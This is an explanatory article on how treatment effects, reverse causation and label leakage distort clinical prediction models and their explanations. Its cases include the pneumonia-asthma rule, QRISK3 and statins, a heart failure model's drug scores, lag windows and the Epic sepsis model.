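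One method searched for if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how a second program then chose among the rules, with a high penalty for labelling a patient "low risk" who went on to die. When that penalty was 30 times the penalty for the opposite mistake, the chosen rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group. Of those, 15 died, which is the 1 percent death rate the project's clinicians had asked for.

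Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule learner had also linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. They explain that the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. This rule was accurate for patients who would get intensive care, but it could have led doctors to send them home without that care.

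Some invented numbers show how large the error could be. Suppose that 25 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care and 5 percent would die with it. If 90 percent of them receive it, the records show a death rate of

$$0.9\times 5+0.1\times 25=7\text{ percent}$$

If 11 percent of the other patients die, asthma appears to lower the risk by 4 percentage points. But if a hospital relied on that figure and sent 1,000 patients with asthma home, 250 would die instead of 70. Asthma looks protective once more than 70 percent of these patients receive intensive care, so it looks safer as hospitals get better at spotting the danger.

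Intensive care could not have been among the 46 inputs, because the tool was supposed to advise doctors before they decided where to treat the patient. A treatment code that stood in for the diagnosis would also have had a low score. If the records had listed inhalers instead of asthma, a reader might have concluded that inhalers prevent deaths from pneumonia.

Testing the models on new patients could not expose the problem, because those patients had received the same hospital care. Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They considered it unethical to randomise patients between home and hospital, and suggested instead randomising which doctors received the computer's advice. Ambrosino and colleagues planned to check their model on data that included people treated at home.

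### Finding the rule and repairing it

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided not to use them on patients. On one dataset, a neural network had an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but people could see and change its weight on asthma. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks too. They were more worried about similar patterns they couldn't see, such as one that might arise if pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment.

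For their own model, Caruana and colleagues used a method that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few curves for pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here y is whether the patient died, g converts a probability to log odds, and each f can be drawn as a graph. On the 14,199 patients, the model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843). Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

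They suggest deleting such a term or redrawing it by hand. Deleting the asthma term gives a patient with asthma the same predicted risk as an otherwise similar patient without asthma, which may still be too low if the patient with asthma stays at home. Redrawing the term requires an estimate of the risk without intensive care, and the hospital records contain little information about that risk.

### Was it really intensive care?

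The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how much it helped them. Van Geloven and colleagues say only that it is the likely reason. Alternatively, doctors may have admitted people with asthma when their pneumonia was milder. Since the data covered only patients in hospital, asthma would then look protective even if intensive care made no difference.

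*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* gives some reason for doubt. It compared patients with severe sepsis who were all in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6 percent of those with stable asthma died (27 of 125), compared with 34.4 percent of those without asthma (801 of 2,327). Access to intensive care can't explain that difference, because both groups had it. However, these rates are unadjusted and come from a different illness, and doctors may also have moved patients with asthma to intensive care earlier in their illness.

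So treatment may explain only part of the asthma pattern. That doesn't make the rule safer, because milder illness on admission wouldn't justify treating every pneumonia patient with asthma at home either.

### Statins that people start later

A less dramatic kind of masking occurs in QRISK3, which British doctors use to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years and to help decide whether to offer a statin. For that decision, they would ideally know the patient's risk without a statin. But van Geloven and colleagues point out that the developers ignored statins and other treatments that people started during follow-up. The predicted risk is therefore the risk under the care that similar patients went on to receive.

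Suppose a group of patients would have a 10.5 percent risk if none of them ever took a statin. Over the ten years, 60 percent start one, on average halfway through, and it cuts their risk by a quarter from then on. If events are spread evenly over the period, the observed risk is about

$$10.5\times(1-0.6\times 0.5\times 0.25)=9.7\text{ percent}$$

A doctor who offers statins at a 10 percent risk would not offer them to these patients, although their untreated risk is above that threshold. The error is much smaller than in the pneumonia example and matters mainly for people near the threshold. Treatment probably also lowers the scores of some inputs more than others. If doctors prescribe statins more readily to people with high cholesterol, those people's observed risk falls the most, and high cholesterol looks less dangerous than it would without treatment.

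Leaving out everyone who later starts a statin would cause a different problem. A person who starts one in year eight must have survived the first seven years, while someone who has a heart attack in year two may never start one. Excluding the later starters therefore removes many years without a heart attack, which makes the remaining group's risk look too high. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Properly estimating what the risk would be without statins requires methods for prediction under interventions.

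The predictions can also change the care they depend on. If doctors stop offering statins to people with low predicted risks, some of those people will lose the treatment that kept their risk low. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox.

### What "relative contribution" measures

Rao and colleagues made an unusually detailed attempt to find treatment effects in the explanations of a heart failure model. They used records from British general practices and hospitals between 1985 and 2015. Each of the 100,071 patients had at least ten visits, three years of records and ten different codes, and 13,050 developed heart failure. The model's inputs were 299 disease categories, 426 drug groups, and the patient's age and the calendar year at each entry. It predicted whether a patient would receive a first heart failure diagnosis within six months.

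It did this well, with an area under the curve of 0.93. Including drugs as well as diagnoses improved its accuracy, so the drug codes contained useful information. Rao and colleagues scored each entry by how little random noise it took to shift the prediction. In simplified form, their search for the noise levels minimises

$$L(\sigma)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(\tilde{x})-s\rVert^2-\lambda\sum_i H(\tilde{x}_i)$$

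where s is the model's output for the original record, M(x̃) is its output after noise of size σᵢ has been added to each entry i, and H increases with the amount of noise. The number λ sets the balance between adding noise and preserving the prediction. The weight α depends on whether the noise raises or lowers the prediction and on whether the patient actually developed heart failure. An entry's contribution is 0.5 minus the amount of noise it could tolerate.

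A code's relative contribution is its average contribution in patients who developed heart failure divided by its average in those who did not. Rao and colleagues interpret a value below 1 as an association with staying free of heart failure. But relative contribution uses only people who have the code, and it compares how strongly the model's predictions depended on the code in the two groups, without accounting for how many people became ill. A risk ratio looks similar but compares how often heart failure occurs in people with and without the code.

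The two measures can even fall on opposite sides of 1. In the invented cohort of 10,000 patients, heart failure developed in 300 of the 1,800 beta-blocker users, which is 2.7 times the rate among non-users. Suppose the code's average contribution was 0.08 in those 300 patients and 0.10 in the other 1,500 users. The relative contribution would then be 0.8. In an earlier version of the paper, the real averages for beta-blockers were similar, at about 0.08 and 0.10, with a relative contribution of 0.87.

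Some diagnoses in the same results also scored below 1, which makes it hard to treat such a value as a sign of protection. Stable angina had a relative contribution of 0.81 and chronic obstructive lung disease 0.87. Angina is usually a symptom of coronary disease, a major cause of heart failure, so its value can't plausibly mean that it protects the heart.

The analysis also covered only patients for whom the model was fairly confident, with a predicted risk above 80 percent or below 20 percent. Rao and colleagues chose the patients it predicted best because they expected wrong predictions to distort the averages. The results may not apply to patients whose predicted risk fell in between.

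### Hypertension that seems to protect

Hypertension is an established cause of heart failure, but its relative contribution fell below 1 in people over 70. Rao and colleagues found that 73 percent of patients over 65 with hypertension took drugs for it, and that these drugs also had relative contributions below 1. They thought the model had learned to associate hypertension in older people with its treatment, and the treatment with a lower risk.

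They then calculated the relative contribution of several diseases separately in people who took particular drugs. In 16 of 19 comparisons, the disease's contribution was lower in the treated patients than in everyone with the disease. The comparisons are not independent, because the same patients appear in several of them. If they were independent and treatment made no difference, 16 or more would be lower about once in 450 tries.

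An analysis of untreated patients in the earlier version also fits this explanation. Among people aged 70 to 75, hypertension's relative contribution was 0.83 overall and 1.06 in those who took no drugs for it. For ages 75 to 80, the figures were 0.79 and 0.98. But few older patients with hypertension were untreated, so the figures for them are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the oldest untreated group is 0.78 to 1.23, which includes values close to the overall figure.

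There is a bigger problem. Relative contributions fell with age for almost everything, including things that have nothing to do with blood pressure:

| Entry | 50–60 | 60–65 | 65–70 | 70–75 | 75–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension diagnosis | 1.59 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Drugs for hypertension and heart failure | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Emollients and barrier creams | 1.64 | 1.16 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
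| Vaccines | 1.85 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Drugs for rheumatic diseases and gout | 2.06 | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Digoxin and similar drugs | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Previous heart attack | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.29 |

In the oldest group, all but three of the 60 drug groups in these results had values below 1. Moisturising cream does not promote heart failure at 55 and prevent it at 75, so the fall in values with age can't be read as a drug effect. Rao and colleagues suggest that individual risk factors matter less in old age, but that should bring the values closer to 1, not push most of them well below it. Perhaps older patients with a high predicted risk have so many warning signs in their records that the model depends little on any single one. Whatever the reason, the value for hypertension follows much the same pattern as the value for moisturising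 cream, so treatment is not needed to explain most of its fall.

Age could also affect the comparison between treated patients and everyone with the disease. If the treated patients were older on average, their relative contributions would tend to be lower even if the drugs did nothing. The paper describes no adjustment for age in the 19 comparisons.

### Does splitting patients by treatment isolate the drug's effect?

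Even among patients of the same age, doctors have reasons for treating some and not others. Suppose that half of 1,000 older people with hypertension are robust, with a 10 percent risk of heart failure, and half are frail, with a 30 percent risk. Doctors give a useless drug to 90 percent of the robust patients and 50 percent of the frail ones. Heart failure then develops in 120 of the 700 treated patients (17 percent) and 80 of the 300 untreated ones (27 percent). A model trained on these records would link the drug to a lower risk.

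Van Geloven and colleagues describe the same problem in models developed only on treated or only on untreated people. They cite a review of prediction models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 studies included only treated patients, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start the treatment.

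The split also changes what information the model can use. In a treated patient, the hypertension diagnosis and the drug code carry overlapping information, so the prediction may change little even with a lot of noise in either one. An untreated patient has no drug code to compensate for noise in the diagnosis. This difference affects the contributions of both people who develop heart failure and people who don't, so the ratio between those contributions could move in either direction even if the patients' actual risk stayed the same.

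Randomised trials have shown that blood-pressure drugs prevent heart failure, so Rao and colleagues may well be right that some of this benefit is present in their data. But their method can't separate this benefit from the effects of age, frailty and overlapping codes, so their results alone can't show that the drugs work.

### Does digoxin prevent heart failure?

For digoxin, the answer was not known in advance. Its drug group had one of the lowest relative contributions, 0.61, and the value stayed below 1 in every period even though digoxin prescriptions declined after 2005. The value for glaucoma drugs, by contrast, changed as the drugs in use changed. Rao and colleagues take the stability of digoxin's value as further support for the idea that the drug could help prevent heart failure. They also warn that causal interpretations need great caution and that their method only generates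 hypotheses.

The stability is weak evidence of a drug effect, because confounding can be just as stable. If doctors kept giving digoxin to the same kind of patient, its score would stay roughly the same even as they prescribed less of it. The model also used only records from before the first heart failure diagnosis, while doctors who prescribe digoxin for heart failure usually do so at or after that diagnosis. Most of the digoxin codes in those records were therefore probably for atrial fibrillation.

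Anticoagulants (0.53) and anti-arrhythmic drugs (0.56) had even lower values. Doctors commonly prescribe both for atrial fibrillation. Anticoagulants prevent clots and have no obvious way of halving the risk of heart failure, so all three values seem more likely to reflect something about patients with treated atrial fibrillation, or about how the model handles their records.

Trials of digoxin and the closely related digitoxin can't answer the question, because they enrolled people who already had heart failure. In DIG, the largest digoxin trial, the patients had hearts that pumped weakly. Digoxin reduced their hospital admissions but, as the American College of Cardiology notes, did not significantly reduce deaths.

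The digitoxin trial, DIGIT-HF, also recruited only people with chronic heart failure, 1,240 of them in Germany, Austria and Serbia, according to the American College of Cardiology's *DIGIT-HF* (2025). The 18 percent reduction it found was for deaths and first admissions combined. The separate results in *Digitoxin in Patients with Heart Failure and Reduced Ejection Fraction* are less certain:

| Outcome | Digitoxin | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
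|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 27.2% | 29.5% | 0.86 (0.69 to 1.07) |
| First admission for worsening heart failure | 28.1% | 30.4% | 0.85 (0.69 to 1.05) |
| At least one serious adverse event | 4.7% | 2.8% | not given |

A third trial, DECISION, tested a lower dose of digoxin because later research had suggested that the dose in DIG was too high. Its design paper, *Efficacy and safety of low-dose digoxin in patients with heart failure*, shows that it too enrolled only people with heart failure. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported the trial's results together with a pooled analysis of three trials with more than 9,000 patients. The society concluded that the evidence supports low doses of these drugs as an additional treatment for heart failure.

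These trials make it more plausible that digoxin helps a failing heart. They don't show that it prevents heart failure, either in people with healthy hearts or in people with atrial fibrillation. Showing this would require a trial in people who don't yet have heart failure. Until then, a relative contribution of 0.61 is a poor reason to expect digoxin to prevent it.

### Painkillers that do cause heart failure

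Sometimes a drug with a high score causes the harm itself. Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen and diclofenac, can make the kidneys retain salt and water. This puts more strain on the heart and can cause or worsen heart failure.

In the heart failure model, the group of drugs for rheumatic diseases and gout, which includes anti-inflammatory painkillers, had a relative contribution of 1.19. Rao and colleagues suggest that the painkillers' direct effects may partly explain such associations. This interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on what doctors already knew about these painkillers, not on the score. The group also includes treatments for gout and rheumatoid arthritis, and people with those diseases may have a higher risk of heart failure whatever drugs they take.

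A reader would not have identified these painkillers as a particular danger from the scores. Cough preparations had a value of 1.45 and bronchodilators 1.52, both higher than the value for the group containing the anti-inflammatory painkillers. In people aged 75 to 80, that group's value was 0.73, which someone could mistake for evidence that the painkillers protect older people's hearts.

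## How can an undiagnosed disease put the drug in the record?

Heart failure often makes people breathless before anyone diagnoses it. A doctor who takes the breathlessness for asthma may prescribe an inhaler, and another doctor may find the heart failure months later. The record then lists the inhaler before the disease, so a model trained on many such records will link inhalers to later heart failure. This is reverse causation, because the disease led to the prescription even though the diagnosis was recorded later.

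Epidemiologists also call it protopathic bias. *The problem of "protopathic bias" in case-control studies* (Horwitz and Feinstein, 1980) described it in research on oestrogen tablets and cancer of the womb lining. Bleeding is an early sign of this cancer, and doctors sometimes treated the bleeding with oestrogen. In one study, about 10 percent of the women who had taken oestrogen said a doctor had prescribed it for bleeding. In another, seven of 23 users had taken it for bleeding before their cancer diagnosis.

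Reverse causation explained only part of that link. Later research established that oestrogen taken without a second hormone, a progestogen, does cause this cancer. So a drug may still cause a disease even if early symptoms prompted some of the prescriptions. The bias can also make a drug look protective. Horwitz and Feinstein thought it might account for much of the contraceptive pill's apparent protection against benign breast disease, presumably because doctors avoided prescribing the pill to women who already had breast symptoms.

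To separate reverse causation from confounding by indication, an analyst has to ask what prompted the prescription. If a doctor prescribed a beta-blocker for angina ten years before the patient's heart began to fail, this is confounding by indication, because the angina also raised the risk of heart failure. If a doctor prescribed an inhaler for breathlessness that the failing heart was already causing, this is reverse causation.

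The two can be hard to separate when a disease progresses slowly. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a Finnish study in which men taking diuretics died of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of non-users. The ratio was highest, at 3.17, among men who had taken a low dose for a year or less before follow-up ended. A drug that promoted the cancer would normally do more harm at higher doses and with longer use. Doctors may instead have prescribed diuretics to men whose cancer was already advanced. The review discusses this as confounding by indication, but advanced cancer is also an early stage of the outcome, death from prostate cancer, so either label could apply.

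### Inhalers and heart failure

Rao and colleagues suggest delayed diagnosis as one reason why bronchodilators, which open the airways, and cough preparations scored high in their heart failure model. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs that heart failure often causes, was also linked to a later heart failure diagnosis, which fits this explanation. But this is weak evidence because the link comes from relative contributions, which are hard to interpret.

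The records of patients who developed heart failure stopped six months before the diagnosis. If misdiagnosis explains the high scores, it must have lasted longer than six months in many patients. That is possible, but smoking could also explain the link, since it damages both the lungs and the heart.

The choice of dates may have exaggerated the link. Records for patients who developed heart failure ended exactly six months before diagnosis, when mistaken prescriptions are likely to be common, while records for other patients ended at a random date. A doctor would not know when a diagnosis was coming and would often use the model years earlier, when these prescriptions would be less informative.

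### Leaving out the last year

A lag window leaves out records from a period just before the index date or the outcome. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, 500 of whom receive a heart failure diagnosis shortly after the index date, and suppose inhalers have no effect on the heart. In the six months before the index date, doctors prescribed inhalers to 30 percent of those 500 patients, because they were breathless, and to 5 percent of the other patients.

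| When doctors prescribed the inhaler | Future cases with the code | Other patients with the code | Risk with the code | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the last 6 months | 150 of 500 (30%) | 475 of 9,500 (5%) | 24.0% | 3.7% |
| 6 to 12 months earlier | 60 of 500 (12%) | 475 of 9,500 (5%) | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| More than a year earlier | 30 of 500 (6%) | 475 of 9,500 (5%) | 5.9% | 4.9% |

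The average risk is 5 percent. If a model had only the inhaler code from the last six months, the code's Shapley value for a patient who has it would be +19 percentage points. If the model had only the code from more than a year earlier, the value would be +0.9 points. Those 0.9 points could easily be due to chance, since 25 of the 500 future cases would have had an inhaler if they used inhalers at the same rate as everyone else.

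A six-month window would be too short in this clinic, because the heart failure was already prompting some prescriptions before then. No window would help with a beta-blocker that 40 percent of future cases and 10 percent of others had been taking for angina for many years, because users' risk would be 17.4 percent whichever year's prescriptions the model included.

### How long should the window be?

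The window should cover the time when the undiagnosed disease can cause symptoms that lead to a prescription. For an infection, this may be only a few days. *Antibiotic and Nonantibiotic Drugs Associated With Clostridioides difficile Infection Risk* (2026) looked at a wide range of drugs that people had taken before a bowel infection that causes diarrhoea. When the researchers left out the last seven days, most associations hardly changed, but the odds ratio fell from 3.54 to 2.69 for loperamide, which treats diarrhoea, and from 5.12 to 3.80 for diphenoxylate, a similar drug.

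The researchers had predicted this fall for drugs that treat the infection's symptoms, so reverse causation is a convincing explanation for that part of the association. The rest is harder to interpret because some patients may have had symptoms for more than a week before diagnosis, some may have had another bowel disease, and the drugs themselves may have raised the risk.

One way to choose a window is to plot the time between each patient's first prescription and the outcome. *Proton Pump Inhibitor Use and Clinical Outcomes in Atrial Fibrillation During Anticoagulation* (2026) did this for drugs that reduce stomach acid, to check a seven-day lag. Its outcomes included bleeding, and a doctor might prescribe these drugs for stomach pain from an ulcer that is about to bleed. A cluster of first prescriptions just before the outcome can be a sign of reverse causation, but a drug that quickly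 causes harm would produce the same cluster.

Analysts can also try several lag periods. *Association of lithium versus valproate initiation with all-cause mortality and incident dementia* (2026) repeated its analysis counting only outcomes that occurred more than 6, 12 or 24 months after treatment began. If an association persists at all three lags, early symptoms from the last few months before diagnosis can't explain it.

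Even two years can be too short. Cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the skin, can look like eczema, and the median time from first symptoms to diagnosis is three to four years in its most common form. Doctors usually treat eczema with steroid creams and may switch to tacrolimus ointment if the creams fail. The creams are more likely to fail in patients who have lymphoma, so those patients are more likely to be prescribed tacrolimus.

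Øland, Ranch and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse causation bias*, simulated this situation, assuming that neither drug affected the cancer. In their main version, 5 percent of patients with real eczema switched to tacrolimus, compared with 25 percent of those with undiagnosed lymphoma. Tacrolimus users then appeared to develop lymphoma at 3.09 times the rate of steroid users. The ratio fell to 1.14 when 20 percent of the patients with real eczema switched. It was 1.44 with the original switching rates but much faster diagnosis.

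Comparing two drugs for what looked like the same condition did not prevent this bias, because doctors gave the second drug to people who were more likely to have been misdiagnosed. Øland and colleagues work for LEO Pharma, which sells tacrolimus ointment. Their simulation shows how large the bias could be, but not whether it explains an association in real patients.

### What a lag window removes

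But longer windows can hide harm that a drug really causes. If an anti-inflammatory painkiller causes heart failure within weeks, a six-month window will leave out the prescriptions responsible. Øland and colleagues warn of the same problem in cancer research, where a long lag may remove a true link between a drug and a tumour.

A window can also remove useful early warnings. In the invented clinic, a patient with a recent inhaler prescription had a 24 percent risk of heart failure, which is a good reason to examine the patient's heart even though the inhaler did not damage it. A model with a one-year window would leave out that prescription. Developers who want early detection should keep recent codes in the model and use a second version with the window to investigate why the drug scores high.

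### Do older entries matter less?

The timing of high-scoring entries can give a clue to their origin. Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, studied timing in TRisk, a model that predicts deaths among people who already have heart failure. They developed and tested it on the records of 403,534 patients in England, and also tested it on patients from a Boston hospital. For each English patient, they chose a random index date after the heart failure diagnosis and used integrated gradients to score the entries before that date.

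Entries from the year before the index date typically scored two to three times as high as entries from five to ten years before it. Cancers were an exception and still contributed strongly after more than ten years. The researchers suggest that this could reflect lasting effects of the cancer, or heart damage from chemotherapy and radiotherapy.

The timing results are for diagnoses, such as cardiac arrest and liver failure, so they don't show how quickly any drug's score declines. A similar decline for a drug would fit reverse causation, but it could also have other explanations. A drug that is harmful only while someone takes it would score higher if the prescription was recent. A recent prescription is also a better indication of how ill the patient is now. Even for cardiac arrest, a decline is unsurprising, because someone who had one eight years ago has already survived the most dangerous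 period.

The analysis also measured time back from the index date, but reverse causation depends on the time between the prescription and the outcome. TRisk predicted deaths up to 36 months ahead, so an entry from one month before the index date could have come three years before the death. To check whether early symptoms led to a prescription, an analyst would need to measure back from the outcome.

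A score that stays high for ten years is more informative, because early symptoms of a disease that is usually diagnosed within a year or two can't explain it. It could still be due to confounding by a long-standing condition. For cancer that had spread to the lungs, one of the highest-scoring entries in TRisk, even a score that stays high is hard to interpret, because few people live for ten years after that diagnosis. The model therefore had few old entries to learn from and may have treated them like recent ones.

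### When the doctor already suspects the outcome

The inhaler example differs from label leakage because the doctor did not know that the patient had heart failure. Label leakage means that the model's input contains information that exists only because the outcome has happened or someone already suspects it. The best-known example is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors who suspect sepsis take blood cultures to look for bacteria, measure lactate in the blood, and start antibiotics and fluids. They often do this before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis, so a model can appear to predict sepsis by detecting its treatment.

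In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how much this mattered for the Epic sepsis model, which was widely used in American hospitals. The model produces a score every 20 minutes during a hospital stay, and they say its inputs include antibiotics. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis developed in 3,766 of them, and in 84.8 percent of those cases a doctor had ordered at least one of the four tests or treatments before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

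The researchers took each patient's highest score and checked how well it identified sepsis. They then repeated the test with only the scores from before certain events.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

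In the last row, the model did about as well as guessing. Sepsis developed in 5 percent of the patients it flagged, compared with 4.9 percent among all stays. Excluding scores after the first blood culture order lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, while excluding those after the first fluid order lowered it only to 0.61. The decision to look for an infection may therefore have been more informative than some of the treatments.

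Part of the fall was due to predicting earlier, which is harder even without leakage. Kamran and colleagues compared the Epic model with a simple one that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no doctors' orders. When they left out scores from after the first order, the simple model's area under the curve fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model. By this rough comparison, more than half of the Epic model's fall could be due to the earlier timing. The method may also have lowered both models' results. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within five hours of admission, which left little time for a high score beforehand, while patients without sepsis could have days of scores.

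Still, the Epic model was of little use to doctors who had not yet suspected sepsis. These findings apply to the version the hospital used at the time, and a later version could perform differently.

The formal definition of sepsis contributes to the problem. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition many developers use. A model that predicts the Sepsis-3 time two hours in advance could therefore flag the patient five hours after a doctor would have started antibiotics. The actual lead in the Michigan hospital study was much shorter, with a median of 55 minutes for antibiotics, but that study used different definitions, and the clinicians in the survey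 were not treating real patients.

### How accurate can a model be from doctors' decisions alone?

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues trained models on billing records from 42.9 million stays in 973 American hospitals. The records list the tests, drugs and procedures that staff ordered, but not the test results. One heart attack patient's first-day bill included aspirin, heparin, furosemide and the beta-blocker metoprolol. A model could use this combination to detect that doctors were treating a heart problem, without any measurement of the patient's heart.

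Using the first day's bills and basic admission details, the models predicted deaths in hospital with an area under the curve of 0.89. A published model that used full medical records, including notes and laboratory results, reached 0.95. The billing models also scored lower than the published model for readmission within 30 days (0.71 versus 0.77) and for stays of at least a week (0.82 versus 0.86).

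The comparison is imperfect because the published results came from different patients at two hospitals. Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that the fuller models relied on doctors' decisions, since vital signs and test results could support many of the same predictions. But an area under the curve of 0.89 isn't evidence that a model has detected something the doctors missed.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how such a model could mislead a doctor. Suppose the doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. A model that learned to associate the order with a high death rate may still predict a high risk. If the doctor responds by ordering more tests, those orders could raise the prediction further. The model could still be useful for planning hospital beds, where it doesn't matter whether staff already know which patients are seriously ill.

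### Recent leakage audits

More recent studies have measured how much accuracy depends on inputs that leak the outcome. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues used survey answers from 442,067 American adults to predict who had ever had a heart attack. They trained ten kinds of model, and all had an area under the curve of about 0.89. When they removed two inputs, a past diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and a chest CT scan, every model fell to about 0.84. The ten models then differed from one another by less than 0.005.

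Some of the lost accuracy may have been legitimate, because angina often comes before a heart attack and a survey about past illness may not show which happened first. Removing the diagnosis still makes sense for a screening tool, since people who know they have coronary disease don't need a survey to find it.

*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and looked for leaking inputs, including drugs prescribed after the diagnosis and blood tests that doctors use to define kidney disease. Studies with high leakage reported an average accuracy of 95.48 percent, compared with 80.2 percent for those without leakage.

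The 15-point difference probably exaggerates the effect, because the studies used different patients. In their own experiment, Hossain and colleagues trained four models without leaking inputs and then added the tests that define the disease. Accuracy rose by only 1.25 to 7.5 points, partly because the models were already 92.5 to 97.5 percent accurate.

Diagnosis codes from hospital stays can leak too. Bin Tareaf and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ramadan and colleagues showing that codes from the same encounter as the outcome can inflate accuracy. Hospitals often assign these codes at discharge, so a code that seems to describe a patient's condition on admission may describe a later complication. This makes confounding by indication harder to address, because a developer who adds diagnosis codes so that a drug is no longer a proxy for an illness may also add information from after the index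 date.

In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) left out all such codes when they predicted deaths in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They also found a leak in their earlier model, which had used the total length of the intensive-care stay. Nobody can know that length at 48 hours, and longer stays were associated with death.

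Checking dates is not always enough, because a record written before the outcome may already reflect a decision about it. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which patients would go home the day after spinal surgery. For patients who did, the researchers used only notes from the day of the operation. SHAP still ranked "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" among the most influential words, because doctors had already written down their plans. An antibiotic order can also reveal a suspicion of sepsis, even if its date is correct.

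The researchers hid these words in the training notes and retrained the model. They report that its probabilities became more accurate, although it did not consistently get better at separating patients who went home from those who stayed. A companion paper, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), gives results for four models that combined notes with other data. Their average squared error fell from between 0.09 and 0.19 to between 0.02 and 0.03 after the change, but three of the four no longer identified any next-day discharges. The published figures also imply that about 23 percent of patients went home the next day in the first test, compared with only about 4 percent in the second. Squared error tends to be lower when an outcome is rarer, so the improvement may have had little to do with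 hiding the words.

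## How do prescribing habits and coding practice change the scores?

A drug code's score can change even if the drug's effect on patients stays the same. Doctors may replace an older drug with a newer one that has the same code, or a hospital may install software that gives every entry a new code. Staff also record some things more often when they are worried about a patient or are paid to record them.

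### Glaucoma drugs before and after 2000

In the heart failure model that Rao and colleagues trained on British records, a single code covered the treatments for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors treat by lowering the pressure in the eye. The code stayed the same throughout the study while prescribing shifted from eye drops of the beta-blocker timolol, which were common in the 1990s, to prostaglandin analogues in the 2000s.

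The code's relative contribution was above 1 for prescriptions before 2000 and below 1 for later ones. The model could treat the two periods differently because it combined each entry with its calendar year, so glaucoma prescriptions from 1995 and 2005 were different inputs. Calendar year also improved the model's accuracy more than the patient's age did.

A change in the mix of drugs could produce this pattern. Suppose 12 percent of timolol users and 8 percent of prostaglandin users develop heart failure, compared with 10 percent of all patients. If timolol accounts for 90 percent of glaucoma prescriptions, the risk among people with the code is

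$$0.9\times 12+0.1\times 8=11.6\text{ percent}$$

If timolol's share falls to 20 percent, the risk falls to 8.8 percent. The code then lowers the prediction instead of raising it, even though the risk among users of each drug has not changed.

### A drug effect, or different patients?

Rao and colleagues suggest that timolol may have contributed to heart failure and that prostaglandin analogues may reduce cardiovascular risk by widening blood vessels. The explanation for timolol is stronger because its side effects on the heart are well known. For prostaglandin analogues, they cite trials that tested tablets of a different analogue for leg pain, and they acknowledge that large prevention trials are lacking.

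They also counted first prescriptions of each glaucoma drug in a larger group of 1.6 million patients and confirmed that doctors had moved away from timolol. But that doesn't show that the change of drug caused the change in score, because doctors might also have begun treating glaucoma earlier, in people who were healthier overall. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that the data alone can't settle such questions, because changes in the causal mechanism, in an unrecorded confounder or in who enters the data can all alter the link between an input and an outcome in the same way.

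Doctors generally avoid timolol in people with asthma or certain heart problems, so its users should have been healthier than people who needed an alternative. This selection would probably have lowered the score before 2000 rather than raised it.

Age is a more serious problem. The analysis used each patient's first prescription. Patients aged during the study, so first prescriptions in later years may have gone to older people. Relative contributions fell with age for almost every drug in this model, including moisturising creams.

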